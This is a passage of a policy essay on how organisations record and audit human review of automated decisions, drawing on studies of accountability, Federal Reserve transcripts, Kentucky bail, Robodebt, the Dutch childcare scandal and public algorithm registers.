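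In the standard configuration, the rule flagged 36% of the answers, including about two-thirds of those that disagreed with the human coders. In the step-by-step configuration, it flagged about 11 of 1,200 answers, although about 380 disagreed with the coders. Even a perfect review of the flagged answers could have corrected fewer than 3% of those disagreements.

The overall detection rate is therefore a product:

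overall detection rate = share of errors sent to reviewers × share of those errors that reviewers catch

If a system sends reviewers one in five errors and they catch 90% of those, they catch only 18% of all errors. An organisation that plants test cases should therefore add them before the system selects cases for review. If it puts them straight into the reviewers' queue, it measures only the share of errors reviewers catch among those they see.

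If people review only the cases on which several models disagree, they will miss any errors that all the models share. On 191 questions, all eight configurations agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' label, so reviewers would not have seen these questions. Some of the coders' labels may be wrong, but nobody would have checked. Leaving out the disputed questions also raised the standard configuration's reported accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its answers changed.

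Yorke also read 37 British and EU policy documents and found that they call for testing and human oversight, but do not consistently call for organisations to report how they select outputs for review. Yorke proposes a short assurance record listing the model version, the configuration, any cases left out of the evaluation, the review rule and the person responsible for the assessment. Nobody has tested whether such a record helps. The experiment covered only one model and one task. No human reviewed the flagged answers, so it shows how many errors could reach reviewers but not how many they would catch.

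### What an empty review leaves behind

Nearly every field of the case record described earlier can be complete even if nobody has examined the case. Some fields can still reveal that no real review took place, especially when an auditor compares them with one another.

| Field | How it fills up without a review | What would expose an empty review |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The software enters it | Nothing in this field |
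| On the screen | The reviewer opens a file and doesn't read it | The reviewer never opened the file |
| Own view before seeing the rating | The reviewer clicks at random | First views are right about planted cases no more often than chance |
| Time spent | The page stays open during lunch | The time is too short to read the material, or 50 decisions share the same ten seconds |
| Decision | One click, or one signature for a whole batch | The reviewer accepts planted errors |
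| Reason | A template or a language model supplies it | The reason cites a video that the reviewer never opened |
| Power to intervene | Someone copies it from the role record | The rejection went out before the review began |

The screen log and the review time are most useful when they show that a review cannot have happened. Cigna's figures are strong evidence for this reason, but an average of 12 minutes would not have shown that its doctors were careful. Stated reasons have become weaker evidence because a language model can write specific, accurate reasons from the file in seconds. An auditor can still ask the reviewer to explain the case in person while the reviewer might remember it.

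Planted cases and second reviews of approved cases give the best evidence of whether reviewers catch errors. But an organisation can make these tests too easy. For example, an employer that plants only transcripts full of obvious nonsense could truthfully report a detection rate of 95%. An organisation should therefore keep the test cases along with the score, record how often they appeared and whether they went through the normal selection, and have someone other than the reviewers' manager choose the cases.

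## How does being on record change reviewers' decisions?

When reviewers know that their employer logs their decisions, plants test cases or asks for reasons, they may take more care, or they may choose whatever is easiest to defend. Researchers have found both effects, and which one is stronger seems to depend on what people have to answer for and who is asking.

### Process and outcome

Psychologists distinguish between accountability for the process and accountability for the outcome. A hiring manager accountable for the process has to show, for example, that they watched the applicant's video and applied the criteria, while one accountable for the outcome has to answer for how well the new employees do the job. A case record mainly supports accountability for the process.

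In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only under special conditions. People have to know before they form a view that they will have to explain it. Their audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how they decided. People should also not know the audience's opinion, because they tend to adopt it if they do. If they are asked for an explanation only after deciding, they mostly defend what they did. In this research, holding people accountable for outcomes worked less well than holding them accountable for how they decided, partly because it made them stick with choices that were going badly. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) warned that accountability "is no panacea" when it drew on the review to advise American intelligence agencies.

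Many workplaces fail to meet at least one of these conditions. If an employer bought a hiring tool to save time, its managers can guess which decisions the employer wants. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) describes a simulated meeting in which advertising agency staff discussed a draft advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

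Later studies also weakened the case for process accountability. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which process accountability improved judgement more than outcome accountability did in fairly simple tasks, where people could consider each fact separately, but not in tasks where the meaning of one fact depended on another. Hiring can involve the second kind of task, since two years out of work may mean one thing for a new parent and another for someone whose licence has lapsed.

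*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) followed more than a thousand people who made forecasts for ten months. Those held accountable for their accuracy (outcome accountability) did better than those held accountable for their method (process accountability), and the gap grew over time. But the people under process accountability shared their knowledge more effectively, which helped others who read their explanations. Combining the two produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability alone and better knowledge sharing than outcome accountability alone.

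Forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, but an employer sees results only for the applicants it hires. It may also measure the wrong outcome. The EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their performance targets rewarded the number issued, and many processed them without a proper review.

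### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, provides the best evidence on how experts behave once they learn that outsiders will read their words. Its members are seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks, and 12 of the 19 vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same for new ones.

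Members had therefore spoken freely until 1993 and knew afterwards that the public would eventually read what they said. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used this change to test whether publication discourages dissent, and found that members became less willing to disagree with Greenspan aloud. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, give the raw counts for voting members, leaving out 1993:

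| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 32 | 32 |
| Opinions that voting members gave | 325 | 320 |
| Disagreed aloud with the chairman | 48 (15%) | 27 (8%) |
| Governors among them | 17 | 5 |
| Voted against the chairman | 35 | 13 |
| Disagreed aloud but voted with the chairman | 27 | 16 |

Ellen Meade produced the data by coding members' views from the transcripts. *The FOMC* (Meade 2005) reported that voting members disagreed aloud 28% of the time, but Meade later corrected this to 11.8%. The counts in the table fit the corrected figure.

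Even before 1993, the formal voting record did not show all of the disagreement. More than half of the members who objected aloud then voted with Greenspan.

Some of the debate may have moved to private talks before the meeting. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would encourage such talks and reduce the public record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Swank and colleagues quote Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, who recalled that Greenspan visited governors individually before meetings to explain which way he was leaning. Later, the governors discussed policy among themselves the day before, without the regional presidents, in what Meyer called a truer exchange of ideas than the committee's own meeting. These talks would help explain why open disagreement fell most among the governors, although nobody has comparable records of private talks before 1993.

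Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked at more than dissent, using software to sort the transcripts into topics and counting words, questions and numbers. They analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members present views on the economy that they have prepared over several weeks. In the second, they debate what to do about interest rates and have to respond to the chairman's proposal.

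After 1993, members used 53% more numbers when presenting their views on the economy. In the policy debate they spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, so the debate became more like a series of prepared speeches.

Some of this might have had other causes, such as changes in the economy or lighter editing of the older transcripts. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members who had spent different lengths of time in the Federal Reserve system. Newcomers have more to gain from impressing outsiders, so publication should affect them more, while a change in the economy affects everyone at the same meeting.

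Relative to colleagues with 20 more years of experience, newcomers began to use more numbers in the first part of the meeting, by about 48% of the earlier average, and to raise a wider range of topics. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as discipline, meaning that newcomers prepared more thoroughly. In the policy debate, newcomers made fewer statements (by 34% of the earlier average) and asked fewer questions (by 52%). They also kept to a narrower range of topics and became slightly less likely to use the language of dissent, which suggests conformity.

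To compare discipline with conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured whose topics other members later took up. Newcomers had more influence after 1993, particularly on Greenspan. The researchers conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

Less disagreement doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) estimate from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008 that publication reduced disagreement with the chairman by about ten percentage points among governors and four among regional presidents. In their model, publication also made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, though less likely in a boom. Members who wanted to look competent and unbiased suppressed some of their usual preference for higher or lower rates. The finding about better recommendations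 depends on the model, because nobody can directly observe which policy was right.

The same study found that after 1993 regional presidents became more responsive to unemployment in their own districts. They presumably had readers there in mind as well as financial experts, so it matters which audience reviewers expect.

A committee that decides whether to release an AI model also combines prepared analysis with live debate. The Federal Reserve evidence suggests that a detailed record will improve the analysis but may inhibit the debate. This is another reason to record members' views before they meet. Members could still talk privately, but anyone who changed position afterwards would at least have to explain why.

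### Signed reviews at a medical journal

Researchers who review papers for scientific journals usually write their reviews confidentially. The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, has run randomised trials to test whether more openness changes what they write.

Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers, randomly assigning the reviewers to stay anonymous or have their names revealed to the authors (*Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, 1999). Being named made no important difference to review quality, recommendations or time spent. But 35% of the reviewers whose names would be revealed declined to take part, compared with 23% of those who would stay anonymous.

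*Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) describes the next trial, which went further. After reviewers had agreed to assess a paper, the journal told about half of them that it might publish their signed report online. Editors scored the quality of 471 reviews from 1 to 5, without knowing which reviewers had received the warning. Warned reviewers averaged 3.40 and the others 3.36, a difference that chance could easily produce. The warned reviewers took longer, an average of 182 minutes against 157, and were about as likely as the others to recommend publication.

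More than half of the 1,039 people the journal approached declined. They did so without knowing which group they would be in, so the trial cannot show that the prospect of publication put them off, although they did know what the study was about. Those who agreed may have been unusually careful or confident reviewers, and the effect on others could be different.

Evidence from ordinary practice is also mostly reassuring. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior in five scholarly journals* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) examined 18,525 reviews from before and during a pilot that published reports, and found no significant fall in willingness to review. But only about 8% of the reviewers agreed to have their names published. *The academic impact of Open Science* (2025) describes a very small survey of software engineers in which most of the 12 reviewers said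 they would write blander, more cautious reviews if they were not anonymous.

Publication seems to have changed these reviews less than it changed the Federal Reserve's debates, probably in part because peer reviewers already write for a critical reader, the editor. They also have time to choose their words and don't have to contradict a powerful chairman in the same room. Being on record may have a similarly small effect on the written reasons of people who review AI outputs, but peer reviewers can decline a paper more easily than an employee can refuse to review job applicants. An employee who dislikes being on record is more likely to stay in the role and decide cautiously.

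### Bail in Kentucky

Reviewers can play safe by agreeing with the system, especially if they have to explain only their disagreements. Judges in Kentucky have worked under such a rule. A 2011 state law required them to consult a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. If the score was low or moderate, the default was release without a cash payment. Judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough, according to the economist Alex Albright in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019).

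Before the law took effect, judges released Black and white defendants without cash bail at similar rates. Afterwards, the rate rose to more than 35% for white defendants but only to a little over 25% for Black defendants. Albright traces the gap to two causes. Judges in counties with mostly white populations followed the new default more often than judges elsewhere, and individual judges were more likely to override it for Black defendants with a moderate score than for similar white defendants. The judges may have known relevant facts that were missing from Albright's data, but the reform still left room for unequal treatment.

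Requiring judges to give reasons did little to expose the problem, because "flight risk" could describe almost anyone with a moderate score. Judges also did not have to explain decisions that followed the default, so nobody could tell from the files whether a judge who held a missed court date against a Black defendant had overlooked one for a white defendant.

In later work on the same reform, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that the recommendations influenced judges independently of the risk predictions. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation to release someone can point to the official advice if that person is arrested again, whereas a judge who ignored the advice has to defend the decision alone.

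### Poland's job centres

Polish job centres show how strong the pressure to agree can be. Between 2014 and 2019 they used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Advisers could change the category but did so in only 0.58% of cases, Maciej Kuziemski and Gianluca Misuraca reported in 2020.

A rate this low would be harmless if the algorithm had made equally few mistakes, but the advisers were poorly placed to judge whether it had. According to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. The way the system presented its results also made it hard to tell whether they suited a particular person. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

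In offices that banned overrides, advisers had a formal power to override that they could not use in practice, and a log would have recorded their obedience as agreement. The managers were on record too. If a ministry can see how often each office departs from the system, managers have to explain frequent overrides but attract no attention if their office never overrides. The ministry could reduce this pressure by also questioning offices that never override.

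### Reasons for overrides only

An organisation can have good grounds for requiring reviewers to give reasons only when they depart from the system's recommendation. People often see exceptions where there are none, and Kentucky's legislators wanted judges to release more defendants. But the requirement makes agreeing easier than overriding. If a hypothetical reviewer handles 60 cases a day, overrides 15 recommendations and takes four minutes to write each reason, the explanations take an hour. A colleague who accepts all 60 recommendations saves that hour and never has to defend a decision to a manager.

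Reviewers are most tempted to accept the tool's rating when they are unsure about it. A reviewer who is certain that the tool misheard an applicant will probably write the note to override the rating, but one who only suspects it can let the rating stand without being asked why. The overrides that reviewers skip will therefore often be in the cases that most needed a second look.

If reviewers had to give reasons in every case, accepting a recommendation would take as much work as overriding it. But at four minutes each, the reasons would take four hours a day to write, and reviewers would soon start copying standard phrases. A quicker remedy is to ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions. If the software picks one case in ten, a reviewer writes about six reasons a day, which takes 24 minutes, however many recommendations they override.

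The employer should tell reviewers at the start that it may ask for their reasons in any case, and tell them immediately after each decision whether that case is in the sample. If reviewers know in advance which cases are in the sample, they can concentrate on those and skim the rest. If they learn about the sampling only afterwards, they are likely to defend whatever they did, as Lerner and Tetlock's review would predict. The reason a reviewer gives may still not describe what led to the decision, but an auditor can check it against the file.

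When overrides are rare, equal sampling captures few of them. Of 10,000 decisions with 200 overrides, a 10% sample would include about 980 agreements and only 20 overrides. An auditor who wanted 100 of each would have to sample half of the overrides and about 1% of the agreements. A reviewer would then be 49 times as likely to face questions after an override, and most of the original incentive to agree would return. The employer could instead keep equal sampling and have a second person examine the overrides outside the sample, so that the reviewer who disagreed doesn't have to do the extra work.

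The remedy equalises the paperwork, but a manager who dislikes overrides may still react badly to them. An employer with several offices could test how much the remedy helps by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of them and comparing how many planted errors the reviewers catch. If the detection rate did not improve, the paperwork was probably not the main obstacle.

### The moral crumple zone

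Reviewers may also worry about who will take the blame if something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest to an automated system is blamed despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

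One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the pilots made serious mistakes and lost control. But the automation had left them with a sudden emergency and little practice in flying by hand at that altitude. Elish, whom the EDPS quotes, writes that taking over at the last minute "is something humans do not do well".

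The same problem arose in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. American accident investigators criticised the driver's inattention, but also found that Uber had done too little to make sure that its drivers kept watching the road. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver could have watched the road and deserves some blame, but Uber had designed a job that consisted mostly of waiting for a rare failure, which people are known to be bad at.

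A role record can help to create a moral crumple zone. It does so if it lists the overseer's duties but leaves out the authority and time needed to carry them out. Compare two invented entries for a hiring manager:

- *Duty only:* "The reviewer must make sure that the tool does not reject suitable applicants."
- *Duty, authority and time:* "The reviewer must check low-rated applicants for errors and may invite any of them without approval. The reviewer handles no more than 35 a day, at about 12 minutes each, and may close the queue after that. The head of recruitment answers for any rejections that go out unchecked."

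If a suitable applicant complains about a rejection, the first entry directs blame at the reviewer, even if 300 applications arrived that day. It might also satisfy a superficial audit because it names a responsible person. Oregon's form has a similar weakness. It asks reviewers to be able to say "it's on me", but the agency does not have to state how much time reviewers have.

The second entry lets an outsider judge whether the reviewer could have done the job. At 12 minutes each, 35 applications take seven hours. If the case records show that the reviewer decided 300 in a day, the fault lies mainly with whoever let the queue grow. The reviewer is more to blame if the records show that they decided only 20 and never opened the applicant's video.

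An employer can write the second entry and ignore it. The limit of 35 protects the reviewer only if someone compares it with the actual workload and the reviewer can close the queue without being punished. In Poland, advisers had the authority to override, but some managers took it away informally. A role record could require managers to put any such instruction in writing, with their name and the date. Some managers would then drop the instruction, and an adviser who obeyed it could later show who gave it.

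## What can outsiders learn from the records, and what should stay closed?

A written instruction protects an adviser only if someone outside the office can eventually obtain it. Public inquiries that can demand documents uncover about as much from such records as any outsider can. One such inquiry examined Australia's Robodebt scheme, and another examined the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Across the two cases, officials wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people.

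### Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme for recovering welfare overpayments that ran from 2015 to 2019. Its software took the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had declared. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and correctly declared no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits. The software would divide the $26,000 by 26 and infer $1,000 of undeclared income in each of those 13 fortnights. The government demanded repayment unless the person could disprove this, which often required payslips several years old. It eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people.

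A Royal Commission reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), says compliance officers had previously examined about 20,000 files a year, contacted the people concerned and asked employers for details. The scheme was meant to reduce this human involvement and preferably remove it. By late January 2017 the online system had used averaged income to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

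This differs from the EDPS account, in which performance targets led staff to skip proper reviews. The EDPS cites a teaching case rather than the Royal Commission, which describes a process designed to run mostly without reviewers. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission found that the automation had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". The EDPS account may be true of some staff, since staff handled cases in the 2015 pilot and the department later hired many temporary workers to deal with enquiries. But it makes Robodebt look like a failure by clerks, when the main decision was to raise debts without any human check.

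The Royal Commission could trace that decision because the government had to hand over more than 958,000 documents. Three of them were particularly useful because, read in order, they show that a legal warning disappeared. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 a briefing told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. By early March the proposal for Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed, and did not mention averaging.

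They do not show who removed it or why. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme wrote that it lacked direct evidence of what happened, so it had to reconstruct events from emails, briefings and other documents. Several witnesses said that a senior official who had since died had never raised concerns with them. The Canberra Times pointed out that nobody could confirm or refute their accounts because ministers had taken no handwritten notes in meetings.

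Other records never reached the stage where somebody had to act on them. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. The consultancy PwC wrote a critical report in 2017 that the government never received. A minister later told parliament that there was apparently no written request either to send the report or to hold it back (Department of Social Services, *Questions without notice on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*).

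The people who received the debts had the least information, because the notices did not explain the calculation. The New Daily (2023) reported that one woman went to court in 2019 and had her debt wiped, but told the inquiry she still did not know how it had arisen.

### The same file, read twice

The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which questioned them and 33 other witnesses in private. Its report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading others, and cleared the other four.

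Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, was one of those cleared. He had signed the February briefing and then presented the March proposal to a Cabinet committee. The Royal Commission had raised the possibility that he suspected a legal problem and kept quiet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission considered this improbable. The proposal was one of 51 in his budget submission, and the committee worked from summaries, usually paying little attention to the attached proposals. Morrison's signature proved that he had approved the briefing, but not whether he had compared it with the later proposal. For the same reason, the case record described earlier separates what a reviewer opened from what was merely available.

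An incomplete file can also mislead a regulator. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government, examined Robodebt in 2017, officials first supplied new legal advice supporting averaging. When pressed for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 document and falsely claimed that the scheme had changed since. The Ombudsman also examined the software's business rules and concluded that they accurately reflected the legal requirements. For the next two years, ministers cited this conclusion as proof that the scheme was lawful.

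Several recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal with these gaps. It called for standards on documenting important decisions and discussions, and for the Ombudsman to log its communications with departments. It also recommended that a department that leaves legal advice in draft record that decision and the reasons within three months of receiving the draft. Such a rule creates evidence of inaction, which ordinary files rarely contain.

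### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax authority's benefits office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often reclaimed a whole year's childcare benefit because of a small mistake, such as a missing signature, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

From 2013 the office used a risk model to select applications for an official to examine. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials were not told why an application had scored highly, so even a diligent official could not have recorded whether the score was reasonable. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and ruled that using it was discriminatory.

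A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public and published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. The government resigned the following month. One of the most damaging documents was a 2017 memo in which Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, concluded that the office had acted wrongly in a large fraud investigation and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. It could not show why officials had rejected individual parents, but it showed that the organisation had received a clear warning three years before the inquiry.

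The parents' own files were much less useful to them. When some parents finally obtained theirs in 2019, many pages were blacked out. In some earlier appeals, even the judges had not received the complete file.

A good public description of the risk model might have revealed the nationality indicator much sooner. It would not have revealed that officials reclaimed everything for a small mistake, or suspected all the parents who used a particular childcare agency, because people made those choices outside the model. In both countries, internal legal advice was among the most revealing evidence, and governments are especially reluctant to publish it.

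### What public registers contain

Outsiders can read routinely published descriptions of algorithms in a register without waiting for an inquiry. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which dates from 2021, gives public bodies a template for these descriptions. According to OECD OPSI, an observatory of public sector innovation, the template has a short plain-language part and a detailed part that includes a category on the wider decision process and human oversight. In that category, public bodies explain how the tool fits into a decision, what information it gives the official, what people decide or review, what training they need, and how a member of the public can appeal.

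The answers to these questions form something like a short role record, but a body can give them without saying how often its reviewers override the tool or how many errors they catch. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, uses a tool that matches the medical conditions of people claiming a sickness benefit. In its published account, quoted by Computer Weekly, the department says an "agent performs a case review" after the tool suggests a match. It also acknowledges that agents might simply accept the suggestion. This is candid, but a reader still cannot tell what the agent opens, how long the review takes or how often agents disagree with the tool.

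The number of UK entries has grown quickly. Computer Weekly reported that there were seven in March 2024, and that only eight of 32 bodies answering a National Audit Office survey said they always or usually complied with the standard. The government then made the standard mandatory for its departments. By May 2025 there were 59 entries, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *Designing transparency for government AI*, on the OECD's AI policy website, reports that there were 125 in 2026. It also reports that by the end of 2025 departments, excluding the public bodies attached to them, had published entries for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025.

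Outsiders cannot check whether departments identified all their tools. A minister told parliament in February 2026 that no single mechanism counts the AI tools in use across government, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The standard is a policy rather than a law. It works mainly through the budget process, in which a team requesting money for a relevant tool must first commit to publishing an entry. Outsiders also learn little about human oversight from the total, since one entry describes the supercomputer that produces weather forecasts.

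The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. Its template has a field for human intervention, where organisations explain how people check and adjust the algorithm's results. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems, of which only 5% were in the register. The organisations supplied the information themselves and may have missed some systems. Even so, the count gave outsiders a total to compare with the register. The UK government cannot yet provide such a total.

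Australia has had trouble with a simpler requirement, even though Robodebt made the case for openness there unusually strong. Most federal agencies had to publish a statement about their use of AI by February 2025. Six months after the deadline, researchers at the ADM+S Centre checked 224 agencies and found 29 statements easily and 101 after a deeper search. According to the centre's full report, summarised in *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), many agencies' statements were still hard to find or uninformative. RIMPA (2026), an association of records managers, described a separate review of 23 agencies. Only 17% clearly disclosed whether they automated decisions, and for 74% the reviewers could not tell from public information. As with New York's hiring law, outsiders cannot tell what a missing disclosure means.

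### Reasons to withhold

Organisations give several reasons for keeping records closed. Each is sometimes valid, but usually justifies withholding only particular details, and organisations often use these reasons to withhold whole documents.

Publishing criteria can help people cheat. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has used a tool to decide which planned marriages to investigate as possible shams. According to Legal Action Group, the charity Public Law Project requested information about the tool from 2020 to 2022. The Home Office disclosed two of the eight criteria, the couple's age difference and whether they travelled together. A couple could book a trip together to look more convincing, but they cannot change their ages. Officials should therefore decide separately whether to publish each criterion. If a fraud team never examines claims below £500, it should keep that threshold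 secret or, better still, check some small claims at random so that knowing the threshold is less useful.

The risk of cheating is a much weaker reason to hide how reviewers work. In a case that reached the ICO, someone had asked the Home Office about another tool, which recommends action in immigration cases. The requester wanted to know what information caseworkers see with a recommendation, what training they receive, and whether staff test every recommendation or only a sample. The last answer might help someone willing to gamble on a low rate of checks, but the other two would help hardly anyone to cheat. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 showed that caseworkers had to explain in writing why they rejected this tool's recommendations, but not why they accepted them. This allowed outsiders to criticise an incentive to agree without showing migrants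 how to evade the tool.

Publishing reviewers' names can expose them to harassment, particularly if they refuse benefits or remove social media posts. A register can give job titles instead. To compare reviewers, an organisation can assign each of them a permanent code and give only the regulator the list of names. Codes protect reviewers less in a small office, where colleagues may recognise each other's cases. Senior people who set the criteria or decide how much time reviewers get have a weaker claim to anonymity, because the public cannot hold them responsible without knowing who they are. People may also disclose more when they are anonymous. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) notes that unnamed public servants told the inquiry they felt silenced when they raised concerns.

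Officials may speak less freely if they expect publication, and evidence from the Federal Reserve suggests that this is a real problem. An organisation can reduce it by promptly publishing the decision, the evidence and any formal advice, and waiting some years to publish the discussion. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme proposed that the government should have to show a specific public interest in keeping a Cabinet document confidential, rather than relying on the label alone. The Australian government did not accept a related proposal to repeal the Cabinet exemption in its freedom of information law. In the Netherlands, ministers have since 2021 sent parliament the internal memos behind many of their policy letters. Confidentiality does not guarantee frankness. Robodebt's officials left income averaging out of what they wrote for Cabinet, even though Cabinet papers stay closed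 for decades.

Companies often claim that their software is a trade secret, and AI developers withhold parts of their safety reports partly on commercial grounds. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a claim in February 2025, after an Austrian phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. If the company believes that this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Most facts about human review are not the supplier's secrets anyway. For example, a company can disclose how many minutes a manager spends on an application without revealing how the software calculates a rating.

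### France's ban on profiling judges

A French law of March 2019 sets the clearest legal limit on making human judgement visible. It forbids reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a €300,000 fine.

French courts were then preparing to put far more of their decisions online, and software made it easy to sort them by judge. In 2016 the lawyer Michaël Benesty had published statistics on how often individual administrative judges rejected appeals against deportation orders, and the rates differed widely. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban on profiling judges in 2019. It accepted that profiling could distort the justice system by putting pressure on judges and encouraging litigants to choose courts strategically.

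Under the law, judges' names normally remain on published decisions, but courts remove them when disclosure would threaten somebody's safety or privacy. A lawyer may therefore read a judge's decisions but may not publish a table comparing that judge with colleagues. Lawyers who appear before the same judges every week learn their habits anyway, so the ban mostly keeps this knowledge from people who cannot afford such a lawyer.

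The ban also rules out a useful kind of research. A researcher in France who used judges' names to check whether individual judges treat people unequally, as Albright did in Kentucky, could be committing a crime. It is less clear whether the ban covers a study that replaces the names with codes, because somebody would have to use the names to assign the codes.

The ban covers only judges and clerks, and the argument for it does not transfer easily to people who review AI outputs. Judges must be independent of the government and public pressure, and they generally give reasons that a higher court can examine. A hiring manager's employer already assesses their performance, and rejected applicants seldom see reasons. The manager has a good claim to privacy from the public, but a weak claim to protection from all comparison.

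### Different access for different readers

Most of the objections above are to letting everybody read the full record. An organisation can avoid much of the harm by giving each kind of reader a different part of it.

| Reader | What they receive | What they could verify | What they could not verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Summary of the tool, reviewers' roles and powers, time per case, override rate and test results | Whether the organisation makes specific claims, and how they change from year to year | Whether the claims are true |
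| Person affected | Own case file, with the material the reviewer opened, the criteria and the reason | Whether the facts are right and the reason fits them | Whether similar people received the same treatment |
| Regulator | Full files, names, drafts, internal advice and planted test cases | Whether the public summary matches the files | What nobody recorded or what the organisation conceals |
| Researcher | Facts and outcomes of many cases, with codes instead of names | Whether outcomes differ between reviewers or groups | Whether the organisation left cases out; why a reviewer decided as they did |

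The person affected needs to see more than the final decision. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* reports that the Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, and warns that a summary may omit facts that matter. If the caseworker relied on the summary, the applicant needs to compare it with the full transcript to find any omissions. The applicant can then point out missing facts that an auditor who was not at the interview might overlook.

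But a person who sees only one file cannot detect a general problem. Several Robodebt recipients appealed successfully to a tribunal, which ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those people's cases but otherwise ignored the rulings. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients did not know that the same argument had already succeeded. The Royal Commission recommended publishing such decisions when they raise important legal questions.

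Coded data can show differences that a public summary hides. In an invented example, five managers each review 100 similar applicants. Four of them invite 60 each and the fifth invites 20. The public summary shows only that managers invited 260 of 500 applicants, or 52%. A researcher with coded data can see that one manager's applicants were a third as likely to be invited as the others. The researcher can't tell from the code who the manager is, or whether the cause is prejudice, stricter standards or a harder set of files, but can report the code to the regulator, who can look up the name, read the files and question the manager.

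In the same way, the public depends on the regulator to find out whether a summary is true. Each year the regulator could draw a random sample of cases, recalculate the published figures from the files and publish any differences. It would have to draw the sample from the system's own list of decisions, because an organisation that chooses the files can leave out the worst ones. Regulators also need the power to question staff under oath, a power the anti-corruption investigators in Australia used. They heard the witnesses in private, partly to avoid harming reputations and possible prosecutions, and then published detailed findings with the evidence behind them. Readers could still compare the investigators' reasoning with the Royal Commission's and see where the two disagreed.

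## What do leading AI developers disclose about who decides?

Australia's investigators could compel officials to answer questions, but people who want to know why a company judged an AI model safe enough to release depend much more on what the company chooses to publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, have each published a safety framework describing how they make such decisions. These frameworks serve as role records, although they describe committees and job titles more than people. The nearest equivalent to a case record is the report a company publishes on a particular model or on the risks over several months.

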